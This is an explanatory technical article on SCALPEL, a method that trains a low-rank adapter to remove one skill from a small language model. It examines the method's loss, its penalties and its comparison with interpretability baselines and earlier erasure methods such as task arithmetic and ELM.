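# Removing a language skill with a trained low-rank adapter: what it shows about where the skill sits in a language model

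## What does it mean to ask where a language skill sits in a model's parameters?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable a piece of text is and which word is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps. Developers do not reserve any of the matrices for grammar, but a trained model still handles English grammar well. This ability must depend on some of the numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out which.

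In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) trained a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, so that the model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on one task while its predictions on ordinary text stayed nearly the same. They treated the size of the adapter in each layer as a map of where the skill sits. How far to trust such a map depends on what "sits" means, and researchers have used the word for several different findings.

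### From weights to the probability of a sentence

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described its path as a residual stream: a running total to which every layer adds its output and from which every later layer takes its input. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the stream after layer ℓ is

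h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward)

with one addition from each of the layer's two blocks.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It contains several parallel heads, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly the head attends to each earlier position. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions into the stream at the current one. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head might copy the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

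The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a first matrix, then applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number. This gives the neuron activations, which a final matrix turns into a vector that the block adds to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this as a kind of lookup, in which the first matrix holds patterns to detect and the final matrix holds what to add when a pattern occurs. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

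Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information that layer 3 puts there stays until a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Finding a fact about the sentence at layer 20 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 computed it.

### Defining a skill by its test

The model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens:

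P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This makes it possible to test grammar without asking the model any question. The sentences "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" form a minimal pair because they differ in one point and only the first is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Its forced-choice accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing gives 50%. Here, the skill of subject-verb agreement means whatever a model needs to score well on many such pairs.

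The two sentences share their first five words, so the probabilities of those words cancel when we compare the sentences' log probabilities, leaving two differences. The main one is between the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". But "on the table" may also be more probable after one verb than the other, which adds to the score. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "The cats are numerous", which could score higher than "The cats is numerous" just because "numerous" so rarely follows "is". The paper also compared scoring whole sentences with scoring only the critical word. The averages over many sets were much the same, though results for some individual sets differed.

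BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is the standard collection of such items for English. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Each set tests one grammatical contrast and belongs to one of 12 broader phenomena, such as agreement, the binding of pronouns and the licensing of words like "ever". Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates written by linguists, with a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. They kept the two sentences in each pair equal in length, by their own count, because a longer sentence tends to get a lower probability regardless of grammar. Twenty people then judged a sample from each set. The majority judgement matched the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgements matched it 88.6% of the time.

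Some later work, including *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), scores the pairs by the average log-probability per token. Fu and colleagues use the same kind of average in their training. Averaging cannot change which sentence scores higher when both have the same number of tokens.

A high BLiMP score supports only a limited conclusion. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the second complaint. A sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its ungrammatical partner is equally odd, so the comparison still isolates the grammar. The lack of variety remains a problem, since a model may succeed or fail because of some regularity in a template. Warstadt and colleagues also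 found that, on questions with "what" and "who", the models they tested more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap that it needed and failed when it contained a gap that it should not have, although one rule covers both cases. A noun between subject and verb that differed in number from the subject, like "cabinet" in the example above, lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 22 points.

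Perplexity is a check on the rest of the model's prediction. It is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in a long text, then raising e to that average. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Llama-3.2-1B, the small model on which Fu and colleagues ran most of their experiments, has a perplexity of 11.1 on held-out Wikipedia text, so it is about as uncertain at each step as if it had to choose evenly among eleven tokens.

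Perplexity averages over every token, so it is an insensitive measure of grammar. Suppose one token in fifty is a verb whose form depends on agreement, and some damage halves the model's probability for the right form each time. The average loss rises by 0.69/50, or about 0.014, and perplexity goes from 11.1 to roughly 11.25. A model can therefore lose much of a grammatical skill while its perplexity hardly changes. This helps anyone who wants to remove one skill cleanly, but it also makes steady perplexity weak evidence that the model's other grammatical skills survived.

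### Reading out, needing and changing

The claim that subject-verb agreement sits in layer 8 may mean that researchers can read information about agreement out of that layer. They usually test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell singular subjects from plural ones using the layer's activations, the numbers it produces for a given text. The claim may instead mean that the model needs layer 8's contribution and handles agreement worse without it. Or it may mean only that changing layer 8 changes the behaviour, for example that some edit to its weights makes the model prefer "is" after "keys".

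If a behaviour requires a part of the model, some change to that part will affect the behaviour, since removing the part is itself a change. But changing a part can also affect behaviours that don't require that part. For example, enough noise in the last layer would ruin every skill the model has, including those computed entirely in earlier layers.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) show that one of the three claims can be true of a model while another is false. They studied BERT, an older transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a probe to predict a linguistic property from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they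 deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

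A probe could easily read phrase starts from the activations, but erasing them did not harm word prediction. Part of speech was just as easy to read, and erasing it cut word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%. When Elazar and colleagues restored the part-of-speech labels and retrained the output step, accuracy returned to 92.7%, which is good evidence that losing this particular information had caused most of the damage. The random control is the most instructive for any method that works by damage. Deleting 585 of BERT's 768 directions at random lowered accuracy by almost 38 points, and nobody would conclude that word prediction sat in those directions. Without that control, the whole drop to 12.3% would have looked like an effect of removing part of speech.

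The scores for phrase starts are near 94% because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this version of the test. With the word hidden, erasure lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, so the finding applies only to the point where they intervened. An erasure can also fail without anyone noticing. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same procedure to a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that erasing even the correct answer hardly changed performance. The model probably held the information in several redundant forms, and the procedure removed too little of it. A lack of damage is therefore weaker evidence than damage that clearly exceeds a random control.

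Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, made the same distinction for agreement between an encoding that a probe can find and one that the model uses. A probe could recover the number of a noun or a verb almost perfectly at all 12 layers of BERT, so probe accuracy alone would not single out any layer. They then traced the encoding that affected BERT's choice of verb and found that number information passes from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

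These experiments changed activations, whereas a low-rank adapter changes weights. In both cases, changing a part of the model can affect a skill that doesn't need that part.

### Modular and distributed encoding

Asking where a skill sits also assumes that it has a fairly compact location. A skill's encoding is modular if the skill depends on a small set of parameters that other skills hardly use, and distributed if it depends on many parameters across the network, most of which other skills share. These are the ends of a scale. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) distinguishes modularity built into an architecture from modularity that emerges in training. An ordinary transformer has no built-in grammar module, so any module for agreement would have to emerge in training, and the evidence on whether such modules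 exist is mixed.

The scale combines how widely a skill spreads through the model with how much it shares with other skills, and these can vary separately. A skill might involve every layer but use directions within each layer that nothing else uses. Fu and colleagues propose something close to this.

We should expect sharing because space in the residual stream is scarce. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. All of these neurons have to pass their results through the stream, so their signals must overlap. Single neurons and attention heads also take part in several unrelated tasks, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, a head that helps match verbs with subjects may also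 help match pronouns with names. Finding that subject-verb agreement depends on this head would then be only weak evidence that agreement has a place of its own.

### What a low-rank adapter changes

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, began as a cheap way to specialise a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weight matrix W frozen and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it. For an input vector x, the layer's output becomes

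h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change W. The constant α sets the strength of the change. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix W and a rank of 2, B (2,048 × 2) and A (2 × 2,048) each have 4,096 numbers, which makes 8,192 trained numbers. W has 4,194,304, or 512 times as many. Fu and colleagues used rank 2 with α = 16, so α/r = 8, and attached adapters to the four attention matrices and the three MLP matrices of the Llama design.

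Such an adapter has only 8,192 trained parameters, but it can change every weight in the matrix it is added to, because the product BA is itself a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix whose entries are in general all nonzero. The low rank restricts the form of the change. A reduces the input x to two numbers, each measuring how far x points along one of A's two rows, and B turns these numbers into an addition to the output along its two columns. If an input has no component along either row of A, the adapter has no effect on it. The adapter could therefore affect sentences that call for agreement and leave most other text alone. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes needed for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank", and on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two was enough. Their evidence came from teaching models tasks, and removing a skill may take more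 directions.

Capability ablation by training means removing one skill with a trained change while leaving the rest intact. The case for it is that switching components off is crude. Setting a whole head or layer to zero removes everything it contributes, so any harm to the target skill comes with harm to others, and a skill spread thinly over many components may survive the loss of any one of them. Hanna and colleagues note that activations are seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing a component may also do harm by giving later layers input unlike any they received in training. An adapter can instead make small changes in many matrices at once, and Fu and colleagues add a penalty, called text regularization, on the adapter's output when the model reads ordinary text. If the model does have directions used mainly for agreement, training has some chance of finding them, while switching off components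 one at a time has almost none. However, the training objective favours any change that spoils the test with little harm elsewhere, whether or not the model used the directions it alters for agreement.

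## How is a low-rank adapter trained to remove one skill?

An adapter is trained like any other neural network, in many small steps that lower a loss. The loss in SCALPEL has four terms. One measures how well the model still separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other three keep the adapter small and limit its effect on ordinary text.

### Prompts with a right and a wrong answer

Fu and colleagues represent a skill as a set of triples, each with a prompt x, a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻. In one common-sense example, the prompt is "What do bees make? Answer:", the correct answer is "honey" and the wrong answer is "milk". Another task is indirect object identification (IOI), a common test case in interpretability research. After "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", the model should prefer "Bob" to "Alice".

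They used Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger language model, to write 200 to 400 items for each of 24 tasks, and removed the obviously unsuitable ones by hand. They trained on 80% of the items and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. For grammar, they used the minimal pairs from the 67 BLiMP sets.

The adapter only has to change the model's answers to the training items, so the choice of items matters. All three agreement pairs in the preprint's table of examples have a singular subject followed by a plural noun, such as "The sketch of those trucks hasn't hurt Alan" paired with the same sentence using "haven't". An adapter could change the answers to such pairs by making "has" and "hasn't" less probable everywhere, without changing how the model tracks subjects. This shortcut fails on items with plural subjects, where making "has" less probable improves the model's answers, so a training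 set needs a good balance of singular and plural subjects.

### The gap in log-probability

For tasks with a one-token answer, the term that drives removal is

gap = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

Suppose the model gives "honey" a probability of 0.60 and "milk" a probability of 0.10. The gap between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is −0.51 − (−2.30) = 1.79. If the adapter changes both probabilities to 0.30, the gap falls to 0.

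The softmax function computes each token's probability by raising e to the token's score and dividing by a sum over the whole vocabulary. Both answers have the same sum, so it cancels, and the gap equals the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. The gap therefore doesn't depend on any other token's score. If the probabilities of "honey" and "milk" both fell to one in a million, the gap would also be 0, even though the model would have stopped giving either answer.

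This makes some of the published examples hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues list the plain difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers before and after training. For "Translate 'sun' to German", with "Sonne" as the right answer and "Mond" (moon) as the wrong one, the difference falls from 0.923 to 0.000. The two words may now have substantial, nearly equal probabilities. But both could equally well have become very improbable, because the difference between two tiny probabilities rounds to 0.000 whatever their ratio.

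For grammar, the loss compares whole sentences. It takes the average log-probability per token of each sentence and subtracts:

gap = (1/n) log P(grammatical sentence) − (1/m) log P(ungrammatical sentence)

where n and m are the numbers of tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", there are nine tokens if each word is one token. The shared opening cancels, so if the model gives "are" 0.60 and "is" 0.10, and finds "on the table" equally probable after either verb, the gap is 1.79/9, or about 0.20. The ungrammatical sentence then has a perplexity about 22% higher than its partner.

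Because of the averaging, the same preference for "are" over "is" produces a smaller gap in a longer sentence, so long sentences affect the adapter's training less than short ones. The adapter can also close the gap by making "on the table" less probable after "are", without changing the choice of verb.

### A loss with no lower limit

The loss in Fu and colleagues' equations is the signed gap, and training lowers it as far as it can, even below zero. If the adapter pushes "honey" down to 0.05 and "milk" up to 0.30, the gap is −1.79. This is a lower loss than equal probabilities would give, although the wrong answer is now as strongly favored as the right one once was. Fu and colleagues instead write that the loss encourages the gap "to shrink toward zero", and their overview figure describes a model "equally confused between correct and incorrect answers".

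Nor does the pressure ease as the gap closes. Because the gap is a difference between two scores, lowering the right answer's score by one unit always lowers the loss by one unit, whether the gap stands at 5, at 0 or at −5. Other common forms of the loss would behave differently:

| Loss | Right 0.60, wrong 0.10 | Both 0.30 | Right 0.05, wrong 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap, as in the equations | 1.79 | 0 | −1.79 |
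| Absolute gap | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Squared gap | 3.21 | 0 | 3.21 |
| Thresholded gap: the gap if positive, otherwise 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing the absolute gap corrects the model equally strongly at any distance from zero, including when it overshoots, so training tends to hover around equality. Penalizing the squared gap corrects the model most on the items it answers most confidently, and the correction shrinks as the two probabilities approach each other. A thresholded penalty stops once the right answer has lost its lead, so it doesn't correct items whose gap has gone past zero. Each penalty has to be applied to every item separately. Averaging the gaps over a batch before squaring would give a loss of 0 for two items with gaps of 4 and −4, even though the model still tells the answers apart on both.

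With the signed gap, the penalties decide where training ends. Suppose that each unit of adapter strength s lowers the gap by 1, and that the penalty is λs², where λ sets its weight. Starting from a gap of 1.79, training minimises

1.79 − s + λs²

The minimum is at s = 1/(2λ), whatever the starting gap was. If λ is 0.5, the gap ends at 0.79 and the model still somewhat prefers the right answer. If λ is 0.1, the gap ends at −3.21. It ends at 0 only if λ is about 0.28, and an item with a different starting gap would need a different λ. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows why training on a signed gap need not stop when the gap reaches zero.

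The first version of the preprint (12 January 2026) does not link to code that would confirm which loss the experiments used, but its results suggest it was the signed one. Before training, given "Diego gave the gift to", the model assigned the correct name, Estelle, a probability 0.312 higher than Diego. After training, Diego's probability was 0.224 higher than Estelle's. A model that could no longer tell the names apart would not be expected to favor the wrong one so strongly, though Fu and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign that the model has lost the ability.

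Stronger evidence for a signed gap comes from the tasks on which the model did badly before the adapter was trained. In the paper's appendix, the original model scores below 50% on six of the 24 tasks, so it already preferred the wrong answer on most of those items. A loss that aimed to make the two answers equally likely would have raised the gap on these items towards zero. Instead, accuracy fell on all six tasks, for example from 23.5% to 0% on summarization. If these figures are forced-choice accuracies, as the main text defines the measure, they are consistent with a signed gap but not with an absolute or squared one.

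Fu and colleagues also tuned the method in a way that favours overshooting, even if the loss does not. They chose the settings that maximised the drop in target accuracy multiplied by the average score on other tasks, and that product keeps growing as target accuracy falls below 50%.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a more suitable target. It defines concept erasure as changing a model so that it answers questions about the concept at chance level while keeping its other abilities. On a two-option test, a model that always picks the wrong answer is far from chance. It still separates the options perfectly, since reversing its choices would make every answer right.

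### The three penalties

Text regularization is the penalty that Fu and colleagues consider most important. For every training item they also feed the model a sample of ordinary text. At each layer they measure the vector that the adapter adds to the output, square its length, and average over samples and layers:

text penalty = average of ‖(α/r)BAh‖²

Here h is the adapter's input. The adapter responds only to the part of h that lies along the rows of A, so the penalty either pushes A away from directions common in ordinary text or makes B smaller.

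Text regularization limits the size of the adapter's output on ordinary text, regardless of how that output affects the model's predictions. A large addition in a direction that later layers ignore is therefore penalized more than a small addition that changes many predictions. The penalty can also conflict with the goal of removing a grammatical skill such as subject-verb agreement. Agreement occurs in nearly every ordinary English sentence, so an adapter that removed it altogether would have to act on ordinary text and would be penalized for doing so. An adapter that acted only on the peculiar template sentences of BLiMP would incur a much smaller penalty. Text regularization may therefore steer training away from the general skill and towards features of the test.

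Because the penalty uses the squared length of each layer's change, it is lower, other things being equal, when the adapter spreads its change over many layers. Suppose the adapter must add a total of 1 to the residual stream. If one layer adds all of it, the squared length is 1. If four layers each add 0.25 in the same direction, the squared lengths are 0.0625 each and sum to 0.25. Some of the spread in an adapter's layer profile could therefore come from the training method.

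The other two penalties apply directly to the numbers in A and B. One is the average of their squares, an L2 penalty, which stops the adapter's weights from growing without limit. The other is the average of their absolute values, an L1 penalty, which favours adapters with many numbers at or near zero because it pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones. The L2 penalty pushes a hundred times harder on a weight of 0.1 than on a weight of 0.001, so it hardly affects weights that are already small.

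Fu and colleagues include the L1 penalty to concentrate the changes in the most critical components of the model. It may not do this very well, because it treats each number in A and B separately, regardless of its matrix or layer. Training can lower the total penalty by setting a few numbers to zero in every adapter, without turning off any adapter completely. A penalty on the size of each adapter as a whole would be a more direct way to find out which components can be left unchanged.

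The complete objective is the sum

loss = gap + λ₁ × text penalty + λ₂ × L2 penalty + λ₃ × L1 penalty

The preprint does not give the three λ values. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to reproduce the work, because these weights largely determine how far removal goes when the gap is signed.

On the translation task, Fu and colleagues also trained adapters with one penalty left out at a time. Each omission slightly weakened the removal and slightly lowered the average score on other tasks. The weaker removal is odd, since fewer penalties leave the adapter freer to lower the gap. Fu and colleagues suggest that training became less stable or less focused. Chance may also explain small differences, because the accuracies are consistent with a test set of about 40 items, where one item would change the accuracy by 2.5 points.

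### Settings

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, each with seven adapted matrices. At rank 2, the adapter has about 1.4 million trained numbers, or roughly 0.1% of the model's parameters. Training runs for 20 epochs, or passes over the data, in batches of 40 items with a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimizer, AdamW, applies a weight decay of 0.001, which shrinks the adapter further. For the comparison with other methods, Fu and colleagues limited every method to the ten most important components for each task.

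The training runs are short, at 80 to 160 steps. A task with 200 to 400 items has 160 to 320 for training, which makes four to eight steps per epoch. AdamW typically moves each number in the adapter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so the number ends up within about 0.0016 of its starting value. Such a short run limits how far a signed gap can fall, but tiny changes in over a hundred matrices can evidently combine to reverse the model's answers.

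Fu and colleagues also tried ranks of 1, 4 and 8. Removal was strongest at rank 2 for common-sense reasoning and IOI, and at rank 1 for moral and analogical reasoning. Higher ranks generally removed less, which they take as evidence that each skill occupies only a few directions. But a rank-8 adapter can make any change that a rank-2 adapter can, so the weaker removal must come from the training. One possible cause is the scaling factor α/r. If α stayed at 16, the factor fell from 8 at rank 2 to 2 at rank 8, and the same learning rate would change the model more slowly. Fu and colleagues do not report whether they changed α with the rank.

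### Earlier ways of taking something out of a model

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, removed behaviours by first training for them. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted its original weights from the new ones. The result is a task vector, τ, which they then subtracted from the original model:

new weights = original weights − λτ

This procedure uses only the ordinary loss for learning the task, with no term to protect other skills. The only control is the multiplier λ, which Ilharco and colleagues set on validation data. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, for example, they trained a copy on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Using a random vector of the same size instead changed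 neither figure.

They compared this with gradient ascent, which trains a model to do as badly as possible on the task. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion. Like a signed gap, it sets no point at which the model is bad enough. But SCALPEL's gap concerns only the order of two answers, and its penalties limit the adapter. Plain gradient ascent has no such penalties.

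Subtraction also becomes less selective when λ is too large. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transfers task vectors between different image models. With λ at 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. With λ at 1, it fell by 35.2 points on the target and by 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. Beyond 1, target and control accuracy declined in parallel, so the extra damage was no longer selective. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) reports that researchers have nevertheless found the technique useful for reducing toxicity, social bias and hallucinations.

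Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, targeted small sets of related facts, such as "a house is a building", by switching off existing weights instead of adding new ones. For each weight in the upper half of GPT-2's layers, they learned a mask that either kept the weight or set it to zero. One term in their loss pushed the model's predictions for the target facts towards a uniform distribution, where every token is equally probable. This term cannot fall any further once the predictions are uniform. Two other terms kept the model's predictions for other facts and for ordinary text close to the original ones, and a fourth kept the number of removed weights small.

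On the smallest GPT-2, with facts from the WordNet database, the masks removed about 1.4% of the eligible weights. Perplexity rose by an average of 591 on the target facts, hardly changed on other facts, and rose by 0.5 on ordinary text. Removing the same share of weights at random raised perplexity on the target facts by 24. When Bayazit and colleagues switched off whole neurons instead of individual weights, they also damaged the other facts. This fits Fu and colleagues' argument that whole components are too coarse a unit.

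The masks did not identify a unique location, though, because there were evidently several sets of weights whose removal was enough to suppress the facts. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting points, two masks for the same facts shared only 3% to 4% of the weights that either one removed. Removing the weights from three such masks together suppressed the facts about five times as much as removing those from one, but it also somewhat weakened the model's knowledge of other facts.

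Low-rank adapters came into this line of work with Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), removes knowledge of a broad subject such as bioweapons. It uses the model's own predictions to define what a model without that knowledge would write. For a text on the subject, they compute each next token's probability three times: with no introduction, with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert, and with one that presents the writer as a novice. The target distribution is then

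target ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

where η sets the strength. If a token has a probability of 0.30 normally, 0.40 for the expert and 0.10 for the novice, an η of 1 cuts its weight to 0.075 before rescaling. The adapter learns to match this distribution on texts about the subject and the model's original distribution on other texts. For small models, a further term keeps the output fluent.

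Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on biosecurity questions fell from 71.3% to 32.2%. This is a little above chance, consistent with a loss that trains the model to match a novice's predictions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.7% to 61.6%. The researchers placed the adapters in early layers, where earlier research had located factual knowledge and where they found adapters worked best.

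### What SCALPEL changes

SCALPEL is less novel than Fu and colleagues suggest in their preprint. They describe earlier editing methods, including task arithmetic, as working on single components and unable to preserve general language ability. But a task vector can change every weight in the model, and both Bayazit and colleagues and Gandikota and colleagues, neither of whom the preprint cites, trained with explicit terms for preserving other behaviour.

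SCALPEL removes the preference for one answer over another, which suits grammatical contrasts, whereas ELM and the masks remove facts. Fu and colleagues also compare the adapters for different skills to see which are related. They put adapters in every layer, so they can examine where training makes the largest changes, whereas ELM's adapters start out in layers that the researchers chose.

SCALPEL's protection for other skills is weaker than in the two later predecessors. It has no training term for neighbouring skills, such as one that would preserve the agreement of pronouns while the adapter removes the agreement of verbs. Bayazit and colleagues tested what happens without a term of this kind, by leaving out parts of their own loss:

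| Terms in the loss | Rise in perplexity on target facts | On other facts | On ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 378 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| No term for ordinary text | 260 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| No term for other facts | 21,141 | 1,697.5 | 0.2 |

Without the term for other facts, the masks destroyed the model's general factual knowledge, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.2. Fu and colleagues check the average score on other tasks when they choose their settings, but those tasks are broad, such as translation and summarization. An adapter trained against subject-verb agreement could damage several other grammatical contrasts without changing that average or perplexity much.

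## How much of the target skill goes, and what else is damaged?

For each adapter, Fu and colleagues report the drop in forced-choice accuracy on the target task, the change in perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text, and an overall capability score. To get this score, they had the modified model write answers to about 50 new questions from each of the 24 tasks and averaged the share that matched the expected answers. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.50. Serious damage to one task may barely change the score, since even complete failure on a task that the model had always answered correctly would lower it by only 1/24, or about 0.04.

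### Five tasks and eight baselines

The main experiment compares SCALPEL with eight established interpretability methods on five tasks. For each task, this table shows SCALPEL and the baseline that lowered accuracy most.

| Task | SCALPEL: accuracy drop | Perplexity | Overall score | Strongest baseline | Accuracy drop | Perplexity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.49 | Information theory | 0.18 | 12.3 | 0.45 |
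| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | 0.47 | DiffMean | 0.18 | 27.1 | 0.18 |
| IOI | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 | Causal tracing | 0.38 | 104 | 0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | 0.50 | DiffMean | 0.25 | 16.6 | 0.38 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.48 | Causal tracing | 0.11 | 15.3 | 0.38 |

SCALPEL lowered accuracy more than any baseline on all five tasks, but mostly by a small margin. The published accuracies are consistent with test sets of 36 to 44 items. If the test sets were that size, SCALPEL's lead was four items on analogical reasoning, two on IOI, and one on translation, common sense and moral reasoning, where it could easily be due to chance.

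The methods differ much more in their side effects. Damaging the components that causal tracing picked for IOI left the model with a perplexity of 104 and an overall score of 0.04. A model in that state can do almost nothing, so its failure at IOI is uninformative. Attribution patching did the least side damage of the baselines on this task, but it still raised perplexity to 19.7 and halved the overall score. The contrast is weaker on the other four tasks, where the baselines kept perplexity below 17 in all but one case. On moral reasoning, for example, attribution patching lowered accuracy by 0.22, with a perplexity of 12.4 and an overall score of 0.47.

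For this comparison, Fu and colleagues report the drops in accuracy but not the accuracies before and after. The preprint's appendix gives starting accuracies for four of the five tasks. If those apply here, the model still answered roughly 60% to 74% of items correctly on these four after SCALPEL, compared with 50% for guessing. That would mean the adapters weakened these skills without removing them. But the starting accuracies are in doubt, because the appendix gives 82.5% for translation before training, while the accuracy axis on a chart of the main translation experiment runs only from 35% to 55%.

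### Trained adapters against untrained noise

Researchers developed the eight baselines to find or explain what matters inside a model, and most don't include a way to remove a skill. Probing and the information-theoretic measure rank layers by how much information about the task their activations contain. DiffMean compares average activations between items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. The logit lens converts each layer's activations into word predictions to show at which layer the answer appears. Causal tracing and attribution patching estimate how much the answer changes when activations from one run replace those from another. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation trace the output score back through the network.

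To compare these methods with SCALPEL, Fu and colleagues used noise to corrupt the ten components each method ranked highest, setting the noise level separately for each task. This noise disrupts the model's processing of all text, whether or not the text requires the target skill. SCALPEL's adapter was instead trained on examples of the target task, with a penalty for acting on ordinary text.

SCALPEL and the baselines therefore differ in how they intervene as well as where. Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference by presenting joint training for removal and preservation as SCALPEL's advantage. The results support the claim that a trained change is more selective than noise, but they don't show which method is best at locating the skill. Noise in exactly the right place could still ruin the model's predictions, and an adapter trained in a poorly chosen place might do little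 harm.

Attribution patching is a good example because it has done very well on the same kind of task under other conditions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind a task. Some methods rank whole components and others rank the connections between them, but the benchmark tests every ranking on the same tasks and in the same way. It keeps the highest-ranked share, from 0.1% to 100%, and replaces the activations everywhere else with those from a contrasting prompt. It then measures how much the model's preference between the answers changes from the original. A score of 0 means no change at any share kept, and lower scores are better.

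On IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, random rankings scored 0.74. Attribution patching scored 0.01 when it ranked the connections between components, and 0.29 when it ranked whole components. These scores don't contradict Fu and colleagues' results, because the models differ in size and Mueller and colleagues tested whether the selected parts are enough for the task, not whether damaging them spares other skills. Still, since attribution patching locates IOI this well here, its poor result in Fu and colleagues' test may be due to the noise, or to how coarse the corrupted components were.

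Mueller and colleagues used activations from real contrasting prompts because these are values the components could actually take, which noise does not guarantee. On IOI in GPT-2, the score for ranking connections was 0.03 when the ranking came from contrasting prompts and 0.29 when it came from average activations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such scores can change substantially with the ablation method, and therefore tests its own results under several replacements.

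### What a fair test would hold fixed

To compare locations fairly, researchers would use each method to choose ten weight matrices for a task, then train the same adapter in each set, with the same rank, loss, penalties, training items and number of steps. They would also train it in many random sets of ten as a control. They should then compare the methods at equal collateral damage, for example by how far task accuracy falls before perplexity has risen by 0.1. Otherwise a method can appear better at removal just because it caused more collateral damage.

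The reverse experiment would take less work. Researchers could add the same noise to the ten matrices where SCALPEL's adapter is largest and see whether perplexity stays near 11. If it rose as it did for the baselines, SCALPEL's selectivity would come from its training and not from which matrices it changes most. Learned methods can be tested with a fixed intervention. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, trains its rankings and then compares them with untrained ones on the MIB tasks.

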